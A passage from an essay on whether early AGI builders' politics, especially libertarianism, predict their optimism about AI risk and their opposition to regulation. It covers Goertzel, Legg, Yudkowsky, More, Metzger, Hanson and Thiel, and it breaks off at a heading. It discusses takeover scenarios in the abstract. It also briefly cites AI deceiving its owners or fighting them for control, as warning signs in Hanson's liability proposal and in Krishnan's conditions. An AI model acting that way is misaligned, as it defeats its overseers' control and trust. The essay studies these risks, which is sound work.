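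He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from discussions and online material:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
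3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion about how a takeoff would end, because he thought this depended on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions.

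In 2026 he told Shapira that even the premise about random minds was irrelevant, because nobody will pick a mind at random. He compared worrying about random minds to worrying that a random child would not love him, when he had raised his own children in a specific way. However, parents start with a child whose brain is already capable of affection, while AGI developers have to create that capacity or hope that training produces it.

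His replies show that the argument has gaps, but not that AGI is safe. Suppose he had granted the first premise and given each of the other three a one-in-three chance of being true, independently of the others. The risk of extinction would then be one in 27, or about 3.7%. A delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by about 0.85 percentage points for each year it lasts, so a four-year delay that removed this danger would have been worthwhile.

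Goertzel wrote, without offering any such numbers, that people who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries were "killing my grandma", since AGI would cure diseases and extend life. His better argument was that humanity might not survive its other technologies without AGI's help. If nanotechnology and engineered diseases are dangerous enough, delaying AGI could raise the total risk. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for hurrying in 2001, but Goertzel used it to defend a project that Yudkowsky's followers wanted to stop.

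He also thought nobody could prove an AGI safe, because a proof about a physical machine depends on physics, which scientists may revise, and because nobody knows how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal. He expected any efficient general intelligence to be partly unpredictable. He was probably right about all of this, but none of it makes AGI less dangerous.

Goertzel proposed to build "artificial toddlers", robot butlers and other early AGIs, study how ethically they behaved, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about a machine turning on people by itself.

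These arguments concern how minds work and how fast they might improve, not property, taxes or the rights of innovators. Goertzel's optimism is therefore good evidence that someone could reject the Singularity Institute's fears without holding libertarian beliefs. He listed Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as others who did not accept the Scary Idea. The list was soon out of date, because in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the most influential book-length warning about AI of its time.

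The disagreement was also narrower than the essay's title suggests. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, January 2012) begins with a list of points that Muehlhauser thought they shared, including that AGI was likely within the century, might threaten humanity's existence and would need careful effort to go well. Goertzel then said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse seemed to him a "stupid" goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Some of Goertzel's confidence seems to come from this feeling that intelligence and good goals go together, which he admitted he could not yet express scientifically.

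### Why Goertzel opposed bans

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) favored developing AGI in the open, partly because they were suspicious of "self-appointed elite groups" that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They also argued that outsiders can find faults in public code, while a secret project might lose control of its work if its leaders became corrupt or a member defected. They conceded that terrorists could copy an open project, but observed that terrorist groups had so far made little use of dangerous public knowledge, apparently because few of their members had the engineering skill. Capable AI models weaken this argument because they can supply some of the missing skill.

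They also argued that governments were unlikely to ban AGI either before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince politicians and the public that useful human-level AGI was close. Before that moment, officials would not be able to tell dangerous research from ordinary software. About a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a definite test at a recent workshop on measuring progress. After the Sputnik moment, the technology would be so valuable that some countries would not give it up, and rival governments would find a hidden AI project much harder to detect than a nuclear test. If some countries broke a ban, AGI might be left to "rogue nations".

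Yudkowsky made similar arguments about rogue states and secrecy in 2001, when he was close to libertarianism. Goertzel, who wanted to oppose libertarian transhumanism "with great vigor", reached much the same conclusion, so people did not need libertarian premises to accept the strategic case against a ban. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 resembled a Sputnik moment, and no major government responded by banning AGI research. However, a law can avoid defining AGI by measuring the computing power developers use, as the European Union has done.

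By 2026 Goertzel was willing to speed up AI. When Shapira asked what he would do with a dial that could make every research breakthrough arrive in half the time, Goertzel said he would turn it up, "because I think I can get there before these guys anyway". By "these guys" he meant large technology companies and the Chinese government. But if everyone speeds up equally, his team gets no further ahead, and everyone has less time to make their systems safe. His answer also depends on his confidence in his own project, and builders of any politics have a reason to believe that their own machine will be the good one.

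Goertzel told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government setting the pace of AGI was "a pleasant idea", but that politics was not heading that way. A strict libertarian would object to such a government even if it were possible. So Goertzel and the libertarians opposed some of the same policies for different reasons, and only Goertzel would have to change his mind if international control became practical.

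### Shane Legg's fear of extinction

Shane Legg had worked with Goertzel and then with Voss, so he spent years among people who expected AGI to go well. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides, which set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

In a 2011 interview, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. TIME reports that he first made this prediction about a decade earlier. He said he didn't know how likely badly developed AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered disease. By then he had co-founded DeepMind to build AGI. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its dangers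 with job applicants to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject crazy.

Despite this contrast, Legg and Goertzel both doubted that anyone could make AGI safe by theory alone. Legg called this a chicken and egg problem, because researchers could not properly protect people from a machine before they knew how it would work. Both men admitted that they could not estimate the danger precisely. Goertzel treated that uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn more, while Legg went ahead even though he ranked AI above every other threat to humanity.

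Legg doesn't seem to have described his politics publicly in those years, so he can't be counted as a libertarian or a socialist pessimist. His case shows that working with optimists did not make everyone an optimist. It also shows that a person can think the risk is high and still decide to build AGI.

### Builders outside the Extropian circle

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, connects his politics to AI more directly than anyone else here. In 2025 his X profile included the word "libertarian". In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he wrote that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people", and that people should avoid centralised control based on fear in both. According to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, he compared calls for a pause on AI, mandatory safety measures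 or limits on computing power to speech restrictions and tariffs.

A tariff restricts buyers and sellers who threaten nobody, whereas a safety rule is supposed to protect people who never agreed to a risk. Sutton's comparison works better if AIs have a claim to freedom. He raised that possibility on a 2023 panel when he asked whether AIs must always be tools or servants, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *What is the future of AI alignment?* He also thinks humanity should welcome AI as the universe's next big step, "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That belief could make him calm about AI even without any political commitments.

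John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, moved into AGI in late 2019. In a 2010 essay on government, he had argued that Americans would be better off with a less ambitious federal government. In his 2019 announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he called AGI possible and "enormously valuable". Dallas Innovates reports that he later left Meta to work full-time on his own AGI company, Keen, and Sutton joined him there in 2023. Carmack has said that he stays away from discussions of AI ethics, which may make him sound as untroubled as someone who has studied the danger and decided it is small.

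Hans Moravec is harder to classify. Goertzel considered him extremely anti-socialist because of his exchange with Mark Dery. But in his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec proposed taxing automated companies to pay for pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth, so that everyone could live on what the robots earned. Few libertarians would support this. He also wanted laws requiring the robot companies to serve people.

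Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, expected that machines vastly more intelligent than people would have almost no concern for humans. Goertzel and Pitt report that he compared this to how people treat less intelligent creatures. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he nevertheless sided with those who wanted to build such machines. Marvin Minsky asked in a 1994 essay whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Goertzel named Minsky among the famous people behind Extropianism, but this does not establish Minsky's views on government.

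Bill Hibbard feared AI that served a rich minority. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse* (October 2017), he called it "good news indeed" that both Maureen Dowd, a liberal columnist, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, were talking about the danger of AI developed by elites. So he didn't expect only one party to share that fear.

### Ten builders compared

An empty cell means that no clear first-hand statement supports an entry. The years matter because several people changed their views.

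| Person | Stated politics | Expected outcome | View of regulation | Idea of safety | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Voss | Mainly sympathetic to Objectivism | Good | | A rational machine reaches sound moral principles | Lifeboat Foundation, undated; Troubadour Podcast, 2024 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Voted Libertarian | Good if competent people build it first | Against | Benevolent goals built into the machine | Extropians list, 1999; Yudkowsky, 2001 |
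| Richard Sutton | Libertarian | Good | Against | Decentralised cooperation with AIs | X profile, 2025; Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2023; The Logic, undated |
| John Carmack | Smaller federal government | Good | | | Essay, 2010; Willison, quoting 2019 |
| Ben Goertzel | "Sort of an anarcho-socialist" | Good | Against bans | Open development and teaching early AGIs | *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, 2010; Goertzel and Pitt, 2012; Shapira, 2026 |
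| Bill Hibbard | Public control over elites | Bad without regulation | For | An approved reward, checked by inspectors | Mailing-list messages, 2003 |
| Hans Moravec | | Robots succeed humanity, which he accepted | For | Laws binding robot companies | Interview, 1993; *Robot*, 1999 |
| Shane Legg | | Extinction a serious possibility | | Learn how AGI works, then make it safe | Interview, 2011 |
| Hugo de Garis | | Probably bad for humans | | None likely to work | *The Artilect War*, 2005 |
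| Marvin Minsky | | Good | | | Essay, 1994 |

All four people with libertarian leanings expected a good outcome, as did three of the other six (Goertzel, Moravec and Minsky). This difference could be due to chance. If four people were drawn at random from these ten, seven of whom were optimists, the probability that all four would be optimists is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7, or one in six.

The result also depends on a few debatable choices:

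| Change to the scoring | Chance that luck makes the libertarians look at least this optimistic |
|---|---|
| No change | 17% |
| Count Yudkowsky as a pessimist | 45% |
| Count Moravec as a pessimist | 7% |
| Count Goertzel as a libertarian | 8% |
| Leave out the four people whose politics are unknown | 33% |

Yudkowsky, Moravec and Goertzel could each reasonably be classified in more than one way. Yudkowsky was a hopeful libertarian in 2000 and later became the best-known pessimist in the field. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates one step in this change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. Moravec expected robots to leave humanity behind, which most people would call a bad outcome. Goertzel distrusted central power as much as many libertarians did, so he would count as one under a definition based on that distrust.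 A researcher could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing the definitions after looking at the people.

Attitudes to regulation are even harder to compare, because only five people have an entry. Three of them opposed regulation or bans, including both libertarians among the five. If the three opponents were picked at random, both libertarians would be among them three times in ten. The builders' ideas of safety don't match their politics well. Voss relied on reason, Yudkowsky on goals that programmers chose, and Sutton on cooperation without strict control. Sutton's view is closer to Goertzel's than to those of his fellow libertarians, Voss and Yudkowsky.

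With only ten people, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. If 80% of libertarian builders and 50% of the others were optimists, a researcher would need about 40 people in each group for a four in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The ten are also not independent cases, because Legg worked for both Goertzel and Voss, Sutton joined Carmack's company, and Goertzel argued with Yudkowsky on mailing lists.

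People's reasons for joining the field can also distort the comparison, in either direction. In a hypothetical group of 400 capable engineers, 100 are libertarian optimists, 100 are libertarians but not optimists, 100 are optimists but not libertarians, and 100 are neither, so politics and optimism are unrelated. Libertarians hear about AGI on the Extropians list and optimists find it exciting, so 10% of those with either or both traits join the field, but only 1% of those with neither do. The field then contains 20 libertarians, 10 of whom are optimists, and 11 other people, 10 of whom are optimists. The libertarians look far less optimistic than their colleagues, although their politics had no effect on their outlook. If people joined for other reasons, libertarians could look more optimistic instead.

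### What surveys add

Surveys cover far more people, but most cover either politics or AI risk, not both. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times in the 2000s. Several hundred replied in 2007, of whom close to half placed themselves on the left and about a fifth called themselves libertarians. In the Extropian poll of 2002, 56% chose libertarian or anarchist labels. Hope for radical technology was therefore common among people who rejected Extropian politics. But these totals don't show whether the association's libertarians feared AI less than its socialists did.

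The surveys of LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, come closer to answering this question. In 2011 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked the same respondents about politics and AI risk, and collected 1,090 responses. About a third of respondents chose "libertarian", slightly more chose "liberal" and about a quarter chose "socialist". When asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out most of humanity before 2100, about one in six chose unfriendly AI.

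Alexander asked respondents to pick the most likely threat, so their answers don't show how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and an engineered disease 12% would have chosen disease, and would look less worried about AI than someone who gave AI 1% and every other threat less. Alexander also described libertarians as socially permissive people who wanted minimal taxes and little redistribution, without mentioning regulation. The respondents were readers of a site whose founder had spent years warning about AI, so libertarians who found those warnings silly had probably stopped reading it.

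People in technology often combine a dislike of regulation with support for redistribution. For a study published in 2019, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies. They found them liberal on taxes, social issues and globalisation but conservative on regulation, especially of employment. Only about a quarter agreed that they would like a government that provided nothing but defence and police, so that people could earn whatever they could. An AGI entrepreneur who opposes safety laws may therefore share an attitude common in the industry without being a libertarian.

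Broockman and his colleagues also surveyed students and concluded that these opinions came partly from predispositions people had before entering the industry. This fits the suspicion that some of the opposition to regulation comes from an engineer's temperament rather than a political philosophy. The researchers did not ask about extinction or AGI.

In 2017 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, identified 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. In 2020 he, McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy found 72 in 37 countries, so the table of ten covers only a small share of builders. Both surveys used public documents to record each project's goals, military connections and work on safety. Most of the projects in the 2017 survey were not active on safety. The surveys did not record developers' politics, so they cannot show whether libertarians neglected safety more than others.

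Familiarity with AI safety ideas is another possible explanation for attitudes to risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, from safety researchers to engineers in industry. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and survival. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Learning about these ideas might make people worry, or people who already worry might read more about them. Goertzel, an early AGI builder, doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since by 2010 he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and remained unconvinced.

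Politics does seem to predict attitudes to AI regulation outside the field. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Democratic officials supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans, but most Republicans had come to support it by the second survey, after the release of ChatGPT. Their party had not changed, so their views must have depended on what they saw AI do as well as on ideology. Earlier surveys cited in the study also found broad support for regulation among AI experts.

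*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct test among researchers. It surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, measuring each respondent's political orientation and views on governance. Members of the public further to the right were less supportive of passing regulation now and more supportive of governments doing nothing. But the questions were about AI systems that might have subjective experiences, not about extinction, and a left-right scale cannot distinguish libertarians from religious conservatives.

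The survey also gives a reason not to assume that patterns among the public hold for AI researchers. More religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage the development of AI systems with experiences, while more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning them. Political commitments might also be associated with opposite views in the two groups.

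## Why did people with the same background later split over stopping AI?

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, More, Metzger and Hanson all belonged to the Extropians' circle and trusted markets more than central control. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop advanced AI everywhere, by force if necessary, while the other three opposed even a pause. People who disagree about AI differ in many ways besides politics, but following the same people over time helps rule out some of the other explanations. Politics could explain this split if Yudkowsky had abandoned libertarianism first, but it probably doesn't if he kept his politics and changed his forecast about AI.

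### Yudkowsky on legislation, 2008 and 2011

In a 2008 chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky sorted plans by how many people had to cooperate. He considered plans that needed everyone unworkable, because a single group could defeat them by refusing. A plan that needed only a majority could use legislation, such as laws that made researchers publish their methods for keeping AI Friendly or punished those whose AIs did damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, so such laws would be enough only if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could contain a few bad ones.

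Yudkowsky doubted that humanity could count on either condition, because one AI might improve itself very quickly. He preferred a plan that a small group could carry out, and observed that raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than changing world politics. In 2001 he had objected that legislators would impose bad theories, but now his main question was how many failures humanity could survive, which people of any politics can ask.

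He was still a libertarian. In Cato Unbound (2011), an online forum of the libertarian Cato Institute, he called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a minarchist, meaning a supporter of the minimal state. He said his politics rested mainly on a factual belief that government action does more harm than good most of the time. He thought that about 90% of the time, somebody bungles the idea or it has side effects that nobody considered. He would not be a libertarian, he wrote, in a world of honest politicians and competent officials, where more government made people richer and happier.

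The essay is useful evidence of what kind of libertarian Yudkowsky was, though it doesn't mention AI. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to start using force must reject a coercive law even if it would work. Yudkowsky's position allowed him to support an unusual law if he expected it to do more good than harm.

### The call for a worldwide halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He thought researchers might need thirty years or more to make such a machine safe, and nobody would survive a failed first attempt and learn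 from it. He proposed that governments should:

1. stop all large training runs indefinitely and everywhere, including their own and their armies';
2. shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI;
3. limit the computing power that anyone may use for training, and lower the limit as better methods need less;
4. track every GPU sold;
5. be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

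In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky explained that the airstrike would use conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for going further. He didn't expect governments to adopt the plan, and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

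Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, repeated the demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely pursue something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed.

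### Which of his premises changed

| Question | Yudkowsky around 2001 | Yudkowsky since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to make AI safe? | At most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI | Humanity will not manage it in time |
| Who leads the field? | The ablest researchers, who tend to care most about safety | Companies whose founders cannot see the difficulties |
| Can governments control computing power? | No, a lone hacker will eventually have enough | Yes, while training needs huge numbers of expensive chips |
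| Must every country agree? | Yes, so a ban is hopeless | No, a coalition could force the rest to comply |
| What can we learn from nuclear weapons? | Countries will not give up powerful technologies | Treaties can slow the spread of one |

Yudkowsky's change of mind about the difficulty of alignment, or giving an AI the goals its makers intend, seems to have mattered most. In 2001 he could hope that a good team would finish first. On 1 April 2022, in what looked like an April Fool's joke, he announced that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Once he thought that no team could succeed, it no longer mattered to him which one won. The Decoder reports that he called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better,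 but said that the law should treat them all the same way.

Yudkowsky had also moved closer to the view of Hibbard, who had told him in 2003 that rich organisations would own the most powerful AIs. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wrote that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the lab, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. In 2001 Yudkowsky had relied on developers' consciences, but he now thought that one developer's conscience would change very little.

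He changed his mind about computing power largely because leading developers came to need datacentres full of specialised chips. But he drew a different lesson from the same pre-2001 history of nuclear weapons. He had once said that he would believe in relinquishment when every country gave up nuclear weapons. By 2026 he was impressed that far fewer countries had acquired them than people feared in the 1950s.

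The later comparison with nuclear treaties has a weakness. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky thinks one superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so by his standards an AI treaty that worked only as well would fail. He could answer that governments want nuclear weapons because they can own them safely, whereas nobody would want a machine that kills its owner. But that would require persuading every government able to build a superintelligence that it would kill them.

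Yudkowsky doesn't present any of this as a general change of politics. In the 2026 essay he still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. By default, he treats a dangerous product as a matter between the company and its customers, as long as it endangers only people who buy it knowing the risk. His view of politicians has softened a little. He told some supporters of an American ban on new datacentres that an AI could kill them just as easily from abroad, and they added limits on chip exports. This amazed him, and he wrote that politicians were sometimes "a lot more sensible" than angry libertarian literature had led him to believe.

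He could have supported a halt even without this softening. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of working, which would cut the risk of extinction by four-fifths, and a 90% chance of going wrong, which would add two percentage points to the risk. Someone who puts the risk without a halt at 95% should support one, because it lowers the risk to about 89%, while someone who puts it at 5% should oppose one, because it raises the risk to 6.4%. Both could believe, as Yudkowsky did in 2011, that governments botch nine interventions out of ten.

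### More's case against a pause

Libertarian magazines mostly rejected Yudkowsky's forecast. Reason (2023) objected that the Future of Life Institute's letter demanded "nearly perfect foresight" from developers, when people are terrible at predicting the future, especially the end of the world. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the 2025 book for the same magazine, Chilson (2026) complained that the book supported an extraordinary claim with thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence it needed.

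Max More called the six-month pause "a terrible idea" in a 2023 essay, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". Cannon (2023) summarises his reasons in *AI Apocalypse*. Some of them were old Extropian arguments that past prophecies of doom had failed, that China and Russia would not comply, and that delay would hold back research on ageing. More also warned of a "hardware overhang". If companies kept acquiring better chips during a pause, they could jump to a much more powerful model as soon as it ended. This is a good objection to a short pause that does not restrict chip sales. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's plan, which controls the chips and has no end date, unless the plan collapses after governments have let chips accumulate.

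More did not want to leave everything to the companies. He opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. That preference is surprising for an Extropian, because developers who acted on it would postpone AGI.

In a second essay that year, More discussed the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI would have to be really intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If all eight conditions are necessary and independent, the risk is the product of their probabilities, which is 0.4% if each is 50% likely and 43% if each is 90% likely.

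Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, such as hacking, design flaws and clashes between AIs, so their probabilities add up. The eight conditions are also not independent, since an AI that deceives people is harder to control. In a comment on 26 June 2023, More answered that he too had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities. He accepted Wood's approach for AI risks in general, but still thought his list of obstacles suited the specific scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone.

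They disagreed more about institutions. Wood wanted regulators to tolerate errors that cause local harm and to be much stricter about those that could ruin the whole world. More replied that real agencies follow their own incentives and are often captured by the companies they regulate. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he blamed for harmful regulation of American nuclear power. Instead of a central department of AI, he wanted to rely on existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance, in keeping with his Proactionary Principle. These tools can make a company careful about damage it could afford to pay for, but they do much less to prevent damage larger than the company and its insurer are worth, even if many people survive to sue.

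### Metzger's campaign and Hanson's alternative

Perry Metzger, who set up the Extropians' mailing list, now campaigns against AI regulation. He chairs Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that aims to "oppose the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. In its manifesto, the group opposed new agencies and licences, which it expected established companies to use against their competitors. It wanted the law to ban harmful acts instead of the technology.

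Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) explained the idea to the US government by pointing out that the law bans drunk driving, not cars. The group seems not to have noticed how much this comparison supports the other side. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but the police can still arrest them because they put others at risk. A law against reckless ways of training AI would follow the same principle.

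The group also wrote that safety researchers mostly publish "rigged experiments", but gave no examples. It urged the United States to sign no AI treaties and to withdraw from any that conflicted with American policy. It pointed to Japan, which shut out most Western technology from the seventeenth century until American warships arrived in 1853. The group also wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In *Alliance for the Future Urges Inclusion of AI Preemption in Reconciliation Bill*, Metzger praised the House of Representatives for passing such a measure in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

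Some of these positions are not especially libertarian. The 2025 response asks the government to fund open-source AI through its military research agency, and treats American military dominance as a main reason to develop AI quickly. An anarcho-capitalist would reject both. Metzger may sincerely believe these arguments, or may have chosen them because they appeal to officials. More would hold AI companies liable for harm, whereas Metzger's group wants to stop states from creating liability rules for AI. The group argues that carmakers might never have built a modern industry if they had been liable for what drunk drivers and bank robbers did.

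Hanson also opposed a moratorium, in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Quillette*, "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?". He thought that much of the fear of AI was a fear that our descendants will differ from us, which earlier generations could have felt about their own. He had long preferred to rely on law over values, and in "Foom Liability", published the same year, he proposed that courts multiply the damages for harm done by an AI once for each warning sign of a runaway machine, such as deceiving its owners or fighting them for control. With a multiplier of three, the owner of an AI that did $1 million of harm while showing three such signs would owe $27 million.

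Hanson's proposal would make companies pay for near misses while courts still exist, which ordinary liability does not do well. It works only if near misses come before a catastrophe. Hanson expects them to, because he doubts that one AI will suddenly overtake the rest of the world, but Yudkowsky does not expect them to. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people who resist big changes have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". If he is right, even people who want a short pause should worry that it might last indefinitely. A reader to whom slowing down seemed rational asked which changes he meant.

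### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Natasha Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, all once active on the Extropians list, met online to argue about AI. Peter Voss introduced them. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who says he is firmly in favour of AI, compares the event to a revival. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives more of the arguments.

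Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built as a "black box", which its makers do not understand, would kill everyone. Researchers who study the insides of AI models might learn to tell what it is thinking, but he compared this to playing a game against an alien who is smarter than you and still improving. He had more hope for making humans smarter, because many humans start out friendly and it is possible to check whether they stay that way.

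Max More asked why several AIs with different training would all turn against people, and why none of them would settle for good-enough results or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous as a machine with one unfriendly goal. This is a better answer to the question about trade-offs than to the one about several AIs, which might still check one another. More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because he thought they were running out of good data and had done nothing truly novel. The models released later in 2026 have made that view hard to defend.

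His other objections were that everyone is already dying of ageing, which AGI might cure, and that only a "global authoritarian regime" could stop people from building AGI. A few weeks later, Wood (2026) answered the first of these in *Removing the pressure to rush*, recommending paying for experiments to extend the lives of middle-aged mice. If researchers could make progress against ageing without AGI, there would be less reason to hurry.

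Sandberg wanted many imperfect safeguards, layered like slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes rarely line up. If five independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts to cause a disaster, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. That works well against a few terrorists, but a million attempts would still produce about ten successes, and a superintelligence might find a weakness that all five share. Sandberg admitted that the safeguards would eventually fail. He thought nuclear weapons need control from above, companies and volunteers can handle computer viruses, and AI is somewhere in between. He took treaties seriously, but warned that efficient AI would be harder to monitor than uranium enrichment.

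Vita-More argued for "bilateral alignment", in which people and AIs each take some account of what the other prefers. She said that she and the others were all good people who had known one another for decades, but "We're not aligned". Friends do tolerate disagreement, but they are roughly equal in power, and a superintelligence would have less need to compromise. She also asked Yudkowsky what he would do about a country that broke a ban. He imagined North Korea breaking it and the United States and China bombing its datacentres with conventional weapons.

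According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". This is largely right, since More and Vita-More did not say they would accept human extinction for the sake of progress, and Yudkowsky did not say he liked world policing. But even people who agreed on every probability could disagree about how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in risk, or whether the lives of people ageing now count for more than those of future generations.

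### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, helped fund both sides of early AGI work. He was a major early donor to the Singularity Institute and one of the first investors in DeepMind, whose founders met him through the institute's 2010 conference. In *The Church of Silicon*, a hostile commentary, Baker says that Thiel personally funded Yudkowsky's research for years.

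In his 2009 Cato Unbound essay "The Education of a Libertarian", Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?* (Dolgert, 2026) notes that Thiel placed his hopes in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea. He did not expect technology to bring freedom automatically. The manifesto of Metzger's group quotes his warning against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". On this view, people who value freedom have to defend technology in politics.

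In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules before the end of the world. According to SpaceDaily, he said in the first, on 15 September, that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", "someone like Greta or Eliezer" (the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky). Reason (2025) reports that in the second he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Fortune (2026) explains that he does not think such people knowingly serve anything sinister. He fears a ruler who wins power by promising peace and safety.

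Arc quotes Thiel as saying that the choice between one world and many is in a sense "antichrist or Armageddon". He already saw a world government emerging in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". In a statement printed in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities in several Christian denominations did not think Thiel's views were compatible with conventional belief.

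Thiel's politics may have changed less than his opinion of Yudkowsky. When Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, it wanted to build a safe AI without government permission. By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted governments to prevent anyone from building one, so a person who had always feared world government could have supported him at first and opposed him later. This is an inference from the dates, since none of these quotations explains why Thiel stopped supporting him.

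People have often used fear to gain power, so Thiel's suspicion is reasonable, but it can't show whether a particular danger is real. Someone who warned correctly about a deadly machine would look just as suspicious to him as someone who made the danger up. Tyranny could also come from people other than those who ask for safety laws. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology.

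### Can a libertarian support a halt?

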